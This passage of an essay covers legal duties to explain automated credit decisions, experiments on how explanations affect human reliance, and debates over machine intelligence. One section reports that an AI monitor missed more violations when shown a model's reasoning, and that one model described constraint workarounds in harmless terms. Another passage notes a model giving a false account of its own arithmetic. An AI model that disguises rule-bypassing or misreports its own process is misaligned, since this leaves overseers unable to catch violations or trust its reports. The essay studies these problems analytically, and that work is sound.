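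### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading European case on what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, someone who faces a fully automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

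Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the company supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK challenged the city's refusal in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert concluded that CK needed the data the company had used about her, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

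The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, set a less technical standard. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the company can't refuse because the calculation is too complicated. A complex formula alone isn't enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, might be enough. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why its real assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

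This standard requires only a faithful summary of the decision path. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a convincing argument constructed afterwards, such as Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanations. The Court's suggestion about different data is less demanding, since Marta's bank could truthfully tell her, without describing how its scorer works, that one fewer default would have got her the loan.

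CK may still be unable to check what the company tells her. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer can see. A country can't have a general rule denying access to trade secrets, as Austrian law did. The authority or court is therefore responsible for checking the information, which matters in CK's case because the company's account contradicted its decision.

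The GDPR's rule can apply even when one company sells a score and another makes the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it. Marta's bank therefore can't avoid the duty just by having a loan officer sign whatever the scorer recommends.

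### Rights to the main reasons

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person makes the final decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope notes. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already give her such a right.

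It is unclear when Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For systems such as credit scorers, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply, and a court might have to settle the point.

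American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. If the age of her car lowered her score, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

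The duty to give reasons still applied in 2026 because it comes from the Act itself. In November 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amendments to Regulation B, but these dealt with discrimination, not the duty to give reasons.

The commentary also describes ways to choose the principal reasons from a points-based score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. It can also use the average among all applicants. These invented figures for Marta show that the choice can matter:

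| Factor | Marta's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent defaults | 10 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Income | 20 | 45 | 25 | 65 | 45 |
| Steady job | 40 | 40 | 0 | 42 | 2 |

Her defaults are the main reason in the first comparison, but her income is the main reason in the second. Shapley values depend on the baseline in a similar way. The lender would probably report both factors here, but with a scorer that uses dozens of factors, the two comparisons could produce quite different lists.

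The European and American rules are all meant to produce faithful explanations, but they require different amounts of detail. The GDPR requires a summary of how the decision was reached, the AI Act requires the main elements of the decision and the AI system's part in it, and American law requires the main factors. None of them requires the lender to justify using those factors. Justification may come up later, because the Court of Justice wants the explanation to help people challenge decisions, and a challenge is about whether the reasons are good.

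A reasoning model makes these duties harder to meet. If an American lender copied the model's half-page explanation of Marta's case into its letter, the letter would omit her postcode, which was decisive. In Europe, the same letter would misdescribe the principles actually applied. A lender using such a model would therefore need evidence from outside the model's explanation, for instance from resubmitting the file with changes.

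### Why explanations can raise trust without raising accuracy

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system offered a trace of its reasoning, a justification for that reasoning and an account of its strategy, roughly what MYCIN, XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN could respectively provide. The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications had the greatest effect.

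This result fits Clancey's finding that medical students needed the reasons behind MYCIN's rules. But Ye and Johnson measured whether auditors accepted the advice, not whether they made better decisions. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where people can't easily check whether a judgement is correct. In those fields, a good-sounding justification for a wrong conclusion might persuade people just as well.

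Later experiments also measured accuracy. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw how it weighted the facts and added them up. The models were otherwise practically identical, so any difference in participants' responses came from how the researchers presented them.

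People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output for a new flat, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, they were less likely to notice and correct it. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the flat.

This counts against Rudin's argument that readable models help people find errors. But her examples involve analysts who study a model for weeks, while the participants were online volunteers who had a few minutes for each task. A busy loan officer may be more like the volunteers than the analysts.

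In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues used tasks on which people and an AI system were about equally accurate, so each could in principle catch some of the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from an American law-school admission test. Working with the AI system improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

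These effects can cancel out. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the system is right on 80 of 100 questions. An explanation raises the share of right recommendations that people accept from 85% to 90%, and the share of wrong ones from 40% to 60%. People gain 80 × 0.05 = 4 correct answers and lose 20 × 0.20 = 4. Their overall accuracy stays the same, but they miss more of the system's errors.

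### People reading a language model's reasons

Language models can explain an answer in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than highlighted words. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affected 308 people. They varied whether a model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it cited sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

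An explanation's length can also persuade people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A half-page about Marta's repayments might therefore convince a loan officer more than two sentences would, even if it gave no better reasons.

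A false claim can do more harm when it comes with an explanation. In an experiment with 589 people, Danry and colleagues (2025) had a language model assess news headlines, sometimes dishonestly. Misleading explanations increased belief in false headlines more than labeling them true without an explanation. Explanations with invalid logic were less convincing, which suggests that people check the logic to some extent. But this does little to protect them from a valid argument with a false premise.

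These experiments tested explanations addressed to a reader. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) instead tested whether people understand the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about which earlier step had influenced a later one. The researchers determined the correct answers by measuring how changes to the text affected what the model did next. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority vote was right only 42% of the time.

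Agreement between readers is therefore weak evidence that they have understood how the model used its text. If three loan officers read Marta's half-page and all conclude that her defaults decided the matter, they may agree because they share an expectation about how such arguments work. They could still use the half-page to find errors, such as a wrong income figure, because they don't need to know which statement influenced the model to recognize a false one.

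### When the reader is another AI system

Companies increasingly use AI systems to review the work of other AI systems. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI reviewer missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, but 51% when also given the full reasoning. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, as Exame reported a week later.

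Reading reasons apparently made the reviewer more willing to accept bad work, much as Bansal and colleagues found in people. But the figures cover only records that contained a violation, and Exame does not report how often the reviewer flagged innocent ones. If the reasoning had reduced such false alarms from 50% to 10%, for example, OpenAI's score for monitors (the share of violations caught times the share of innocent records cleared) would have risen slightly, from 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.41 to 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.44. Missing half the violations would still be a serious failure if each one could do great harm.

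According to Exame, the institute says its evaluations were less effective and harder to compare because OpenAI temporarily restricted which models could process the full reasoning. Another company's model might have been less likely to accept the same reasoning, or it might have had the same weakness.

Reading the reasoning helped in other tests, as in most of OpenAI's 2025 tests of monitorability. Exame mentions research presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which monitors found problems they had missed when they saw only the actions.

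The difference may depend on what the reasoning contains. If a model openly admits that it is bypassing a constraint, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the reviewer learns something that the code might not reveal. If it describes the same kind of workaround in harmless terms, as GPT-6 Astra did, the reviewer has an excuse to accept it.

A reviewer could look for admissions in the text without accepting its excuses. It could judge the actions first, then judge the actions and reasoning together, and flag the record if either review found a problem. Because a violation would escape only if both reviews missed it, this procedure would miss at most 19% of violations in the institute's records, assuming the reviewer reached the same verdicts as before. But it would also combine the false alarms from both reviews.

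### What makes a mistake visible

People can use explanations to catch errors if checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, in which a simulated AI system helped participants find the way out of a maze. People relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard but the explanation was easy to check. They also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

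Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations rarely help people do better than either they or the AI system could do alone, because most don't let people verify the answer. A route drawn on a maze does, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review are much less useful, since a reader still has to decide whether the review is positive. This difference accounts for most of the results above. Sources helped Kim and colleagues' participants by giving them something to compare with the model's answer, whereas longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment just gave people more to read.

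The order in which people receive information matters too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs on 199 people, including one that made them decide before they saw the AI system's advice. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with an explanation alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a bank that asked its loan officers which version they preferred would probably choose a less effective one.

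A reader can also benefit from hearing the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story. Human judges couldn't read the story, but they could see which quotations from it were genuine. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and did better than judges who heard from only one model. A bank could ask a second model to argue for approving Marta's loan. But both models might overlook the same fact, and neither argument would show why the first model had refused her.

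Unlike the loan officer, Marta knows her own finances but can't see the bank's records or other applicants' files. If the letter says she has recently defaulted on two debts, she can check that against her bank statements. She might find that one of the debts belongs to someone with a similar name, and she could then ask the bank to correct its data and reconsider. If the letter says only that her overall profile suggests a high risk, she has nothing to check that against, even if it is true.

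Checking the letter wouldn't reveal a reason the bank left out, such as her postcode. If the bank refused to rerun her file to look for one, a data protection authority or court would have to make it do so.

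## Is reasoned judgement the mark of machine intelligence?

Marta can use the bank's stated reasons to find a mistake whether or not the model that wrote them is intelligent. But some psychologists and philosophers think an intelligent system has to reach its judgements by reasoning, not just produce the right ones.

The view that reasoned judgement is the mark of machine intelligence can mean three things. The process behind a decision might be evidence of intelligence, as a student's working is evidence that she didn't copy the answer. Or it might be part of what intelligence is, so that a system with the wrong process wouldn't be intelligent however well it performed. Rapaport similarly separates what intelligence is from how to detect it. The third possibility is that the process matters for trust, even if nobody settles what intelligence is.

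### Three steps to replace the Turing test

Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023), in *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, say that chatbots already pass Turing's test without thinking. They would replace it with a narrower question, whether a program reasons as people do, and would treat the program like a participant in a psychology study:

1. Give it experiments in which people's inferences differ from standard logic. If its answers differ significantly from people's, it fails.
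2. If they don't, ask it to explain its answers, to see whether it understands its own way of reasoning.
3. If it passes that too, examine its source code for the main components of programs that simulate human reasoning.

One of Johnson-Laird and Ragni's questions is whether it follows from "Ann is intelligent" that Ann is intelligent or rich, or both. In standard logic it does, since an "or" statement is true if either part is true, but people reject the inference. In the second step, the researchers would look for an explanation, such as that nothing in the premise supports the possibility that Ann is rich.

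The test is based on the theory of mental models, according to which people imagine the possibilities that the premises describe, then draw conclusions that hold in at least one of them without excluding the others. People therefore infer from "it is cold or cloudy" that it is possibly cold. Standard logics of possibility don't allow this inference, because the premise would still be true on a cloudy day when cold was impossible.

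A program that accepts the conclusion about Ann fails the first step, even though its logic is correct. Block's Martians, who are intelligent but think very differently from us, would probably fail too. Johnson-Laird and Ragni claim only to test for human-like reasoning, so failing is weak evidence that a system doesn't reason at all. The test could also favour a very limited program, such as David Guerth's, which reasons about possibilities according to the theory of mental models. It should do well in the relevant experiments and has the right kind of code, but that hardly makes it more intelligent than a language model that can write proofs.

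### Giving the test to GPT-6 Astra

Researchers could carry out the first step on a current reasoning model such as GPT-6 Astra. *CogGym* (2026) re-implements published experiments to compare people with models, and some of the original experimenters helped check the new versions. Johnson-Laird's questions may be in Astra's training data, so the researchers would have to write new ones.

They would also need enough answers. Suppose 16 out of 20 people reject the inference about Ann, but Astra rejects it in only 11 out of 20 runs. That difference wouldn't be significant under the usual statistical tests, so Astra would pass. With 100 people and 100 runs, the same percentages would differ significantly, and Astra would fail.

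The second step is easy to carry out but hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a human-sounding but false explanation of how it had added 36 and 59. Researchers could make the step stricter by changing the premise. If Astra says it rejected the conclusion because nothing suggested that Ann might be rich, they could add that she may have inherited a fortune and ask again. If Astra still rejected the conclusion, its explanation would be doubtful. If it accepted the conclusion, the explanation would fit its behaviour, though Astra might have worked out what a person would say instead of examining its own reasoning. People often invent reasons for their choices, so they might not pass a stricter test either.

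The third step suits a program like MYCIN, whose rules people can read. A language model's source code mostly describes how to combine its weights with its input, and the same code would run a model with random weights. Johnson-Laird and Ragni accept that the result for deep learning is "equivocal" until another algorithm can explain how the program reasons.

Attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens provide a small part of such an explanation. Researchers would have to find a fast, intuitive system, a slower one that can withdraw its conclusions, and a mechanism that adjusts the meaning of words such as "or" to their context. They could check whether the concept "rich" is active when a model considers Ann, then strengthen it and see whether the model's answer changes. But the lens reads single words, so it couldn't distinguish "Ann is possibly rich" from "Ann is not rich". Only OpenAI could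 run this experiment on Astra, because outsiders don't have its weights.

### What a correct answer leaves open

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) objects in general to evaluating systems only by their output. Someone who sees only an output can't tell which possible mechanism produced it. A system might solve a mathematics problem by working through it, remembering a similar problem or picking up on the wording of the question.

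Konigsberg therefore distinguishes performance claims from construct claims. "GPT-4 scores 86% on this benchmark" is a performance claim, while "GPT-4 understands language" is a construct claim, about a property the benchmark is supposed to measure. He thinks construct claims need separate evidence, which researchers can get by altering the questions, disabling parts of the model, testing whether its skills transfer to new subjects, or tracking how those skills develop during training.

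One of his examples is a school problem about the cost of some apples, to which researchers add the irrelevant fact that there are 15 books on a shelf. In 2023 experiments, additions like this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. Those models are long out of date, but the result showed a weakness in their method that was not visible in their original scores.

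However, the researchers found that weakness by changing the questions and comparing the answers, which is a test of behaviour. Konigsberg says no benchmark limited to inputs and outputs could solve the problem, yet he counts this kind of test as evidence about process. His argument is stronger against relying on a single score than against relying on behaviour.

His main example from psychology supports this reading. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block structures and asked whether both showed the same object. When the objects matched, people took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of rotation between the two drawings. Shepard and Metzler concluded that people were turning a mental image at a steady speed. They had no access to anyone's brain, but they measured how long people took to answer as well as whether the answers were right.

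Konigsberg also wants anyone who claims that a system is reasoning to say what would refute the claim. If Marta's bank says that its model weighs her repayments against her income, the bank should predict that the model will refuse her if her repayments are large enough, and that a different postcode won't change the result. If only the postcode changes the result, the bank's claim is false.

### Calculation and judgement

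In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, argued that even a very capable computer only calculates, while people can also exercise judgement, which draws on the experience of living a human life. He recalled that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked him what judges know that we can't tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum replied that we shouldn't let computers make certain decisions, even if they could. That is a claim about what we should delegate, so evidence that a computer is intelligent wouldn't refute it.

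In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. A system that reckons can process representations with great skill. A system with judgement also understands that its representations are about a world that may differ from them, and cares about getting that world right.

Suppose Marta's file lists two defaults, but one belongs to someone with a similar name. A system that only reckons would correctly calculate a score from the wrong facts. A lender with judgement would treat the file as claims about Marta that might be mistaken, and would check anything that looked odd.

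An AI agent with access to other records might check the name too. Smith could ask whether the agent cared about the truth or had only learned to run the check, but it is unclear what would settle that. Researchers can test for caring if it means persistently looking for errors and correcting them. If it means something more, Smith needs to say how we could recognise it in a machine, since he doesn't claim that no machine could ever have judgement.

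### Giving and asking for reasons

Some philosophers connect thought with reasons without relying on what happens inside the thinker. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her state of mind in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing what caused that state.

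Robert Brandom developed this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He considers a parrot that has learned to say "red" whenever it sees something red. It may be as reliable as a person, but it can't use "that's red" as a reason to conclude that the thing is coloured, or to deny that it is green. For Brandom, a person who makes a claim takes on a commitment. Others can ask her to defend it, and she may lose her entitlement to it if she can't.

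A language model can easily produce the inferences that the parrot can't, but it may have more trouble keeping its commitments. If the bank's model cites Marta's defaults as its reason for refusing her, and she proves that the debts aren't hers, it should change its recommendation or give another reason. A model that agrees with Marta in one conversation and with the bank in the next isn't committed to either claim.

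On Brandom's account, a reason for a decision doesn't have to be its cause. A model could take part in the exchange of reasons even if its explanations were unfaithful, as long as it defended its claims and gave them up when it should. His view therefore supports asking a system to justify its decisions, but not necessarily examining how it reached them.

On Brandom's account, thought depends partly on how a community treats its members. In *Intelligence is not deception*, Pantsar (2025) proposes a test in which an AI system joins a group of people who already interact regularly, and passes if they can't identify it as a machine after enough interactions. Pantsar wants to remove the deception from Turing's game, but the system still fails if someone recognises it as a machine. Brandom's account suggests dropping that condition, since people could know that a member of their group was a machine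 and still hold it to what it said.

### Judging by performance

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, is the best-known recent argument for judging intelligence by behaviour. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AI does have it. They hold that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning abilities in many fields, which a pocket calculator lacks, and depth, meaning strong performance within those fields. When we credit other people with understanding, we "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" rather than look inside their heads, according to a passage in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen and colleagues think we should treat machines the same way.

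Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes the three levels of evidence they use:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
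- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues claimed only the first two levels for the models of early 2026.

Chen and colleagues also argue that critics demand more of machines than of people, who have false memories too and never master every subject. Language models need far more examples than children do to learn a language, but someone who takes ten years to master chess can be as good as someone who takes one. They accept that models don't form independent goals as people do, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked.

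Some of the replies are about the word "general". Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. They then call it biased to expect a machine to control a body, although controlling a body seems to be one of those tasks. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from discussing general intelligence to using the term "artificial general intelligence". Changing the definition could settle this part of the dispute without anyone learning more about the models.

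### Does knowing the mechanism change the verdict?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, objects that Block's lookup machine could give all the right answers without being intelligent. He adds that we have evidence beyond behaviour when we judge people, because we know that a human brain produced the answer. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but she should look more closely if she knows that someone has been selling good imitations. Konigsberg similarly argues that we believe someone who reports pain partly because we know that she has a nervous system and grew up learning what pain is.

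Maudlin and Konigsberg give good reasons to want more evidence of intelligence from a machine than from a person, but broad performance is still substantial evidence. No physically possible machine could do all that current models do by looking up answers in a complete list, so a more general mechanism must produce much of their success.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that similar answers can hide different kinds of judgement. They cite an experiment in which people and language models often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. This is a good reason to examine more than whether the answers match. As in Konigsberg's apples example, a fuller test of behaviour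 revealed the difference.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) finds it circular to build a system to pass certain tests and then evaluate it with the same tests. This objection is strong against tests of conversation, because developers train models to write text that people like, but it is weaker against mathematical proofs. Training a model to write proofs doesn't make a bad proof valid, and a proof checker's result doesn't depend on whether the text sounds human.

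Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature. He argues that we can already sufficiently explain what language models do, because we know that they work by predicting tokens, so we needn't suppose that they are intelligent. To establish that a machine is intelligent, he would want evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

No ordinary computer program could meet that standard, because its computations always account for its output. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could answer that the human case is different because we formed the concept of intelligence from human beings. But that would be a reason to compare the machine's mechanism with ours, not to exclude the machine because we know how it works.

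"Token prediction" describes a task that a model could perform by many different procedures. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, compare token prediction with evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave descendants, but calling people just "next-child producers" wouldn't show that they can't think, because a simple objective can produce a complicated system. Hussain and colleagues don't claim this proves that language models can think, and they want researchers to focus on what is observable.

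### Between behaviour and process

A definition can refer to a system's internals without requiring human-like reasoning. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes that a system *S* knows a domain if

*N*(*S*, *n*) → ∞ while *C*(*S*) stays fixed.

Here *n* is the size of the domain (such as the number of digits in an addition), *N* is the number of independent outputs, and *C* measures the system's size. A table of the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers, from 00 to 99, needs 10,000 entries, and one for ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰. A program that carries digits handles both with the same few rules, so the program, unlike the table, knows addition.

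This definition explains what is wrong with Block's machine without requiring a theory of human thought. But a pocket calculator's method works for numbers of any length, given enough memory, so knowing a domain in this sense falls well short of general intelligence. The definition also doesn't distinguish compact programs that use different methods.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) treats the process as part of what intelligence is. It lists features such as trying and revising possibilities, working on something over time, dealing with uncertainty and responding to feedback from the environment. A mathematician who abandons several approaches to a problem shows some of these features. Scout bees looking for a nest site do too, so a process can have them without anyone stating a reason. The list is more specific than Block's "richness" of processing, though researchers would still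 need a way to tell a system that has a feature from one that merely displays it.

### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought it was a mistake to look for a piece of reasoning behind every intelligent action. He called the mistake the "intellectualist legend". His argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that acting intelligently requires first thinking about how to act.
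2. Thinking is itself something we can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. To think intelligently, we would therefore have to think first about how to think.
4. That earlier thinking would need still earlier thinking, and so on, so nobody could ever begin.

Ryle concluded that some intelligent actions need no prior reasoning. Witty people, for example, often can't state any rules for making jokes.

The argument applies to a reasoning model, which has no written reasoning to guide it when it writes the first sentence of its chain of thought. If only written reasoning could make a step intelligent, that sentence wouldn't be intelligent, and neither would any sentence the model wrote to justify it. At some point the network has to produce a sensible sentence without first writing out the reasoning behind it.

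Ryle's regress doesn't refute Block's psychologism, however, because the internal processing that Block requires needn't consist of further intelligent actions. A network layer can multiply numbers without any prior reasoning about how to do it. In a related reply, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowledge of a fact can guide someone's actions without a separate act of contemplating that fact, so the regress need not start.

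### Experts who can't explain

In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a burning house and sprayed the fire in the kitchen, which didn't respond as he expected. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant hadn't suspected a basement fire and attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein thinks he had noticed that the room was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire.

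The lieutenant made an intelligent decision that he couldn't justify at the time, much as the physicians struggled to give Clancey reasons for their rules. He would have failed a test that required him to state his reasons. But he seems to have responded to good reasons, since the heat and the quiet were evidence of danger. Responding to reasons is therefore a more plausible requirement for intelligence than being able to report them.

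In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, not to reach better conclusions on their own. This would explain why people are often careless with their own arguments but demanding with other people's.

Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. The researchers later showed each participant one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. Among those who didn't recognise it as their own, more than half rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

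If Mercier and Sperber are right, a machine that uses reasons mainly to defend conclusions it has already reached is reasoning much as people do. Their theory also suggests testing how a system evaluates reasons as well as how it produces them. A bank could give its model good and bad arguments for reversing a refusal. If the model reversed its decision after 80% of the good arguments and only 5% of the bad ones, it would be responding to the reasons, but if it also reversed after 70% of the bad ones, it would mostly be giving in to pressure.

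But a theory about human evolution can't establish what reasoning does in a language model. A model's chain of thought can help it reach an answer even if nobody reads it.

### Trust without a verdict on intelligence

A bank doesn't have to decide whether its model is intelligent before asking how it works. Suppose two models are each right about 90% of the familiar applications that make up 95% of the total. On unusual applications, the first is right 50% of the time and the second 80%. Their overall scores are

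0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 88%

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 89.5%.

The scores look almost the same, but an unusual applicant has a much better chance of a correct decision from the second model. If the bank knew that the first model relied on resemblance to old files, it would have reason to test unusual cases separately or send them to a person. Konigsberg makes the same argument about a medical system given a combination of symptoms missing from its training data.

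Babic and colleagues would answer that reliability and good justification can be enough for trust, even if nobody can explain the system. That is reasonable where people can measure reliability in the conditions that matter. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude something similar about human experts in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), where they argue that we can trust an expert's intuition if the field has regular patterns and the expert has had plenty of practice with good feedback.

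A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and it usually never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly refuses people from Marta's district, the mistake won't show up in the repayment records, because those people never got a loan. To find it, the bank would have to examine how the model decides.
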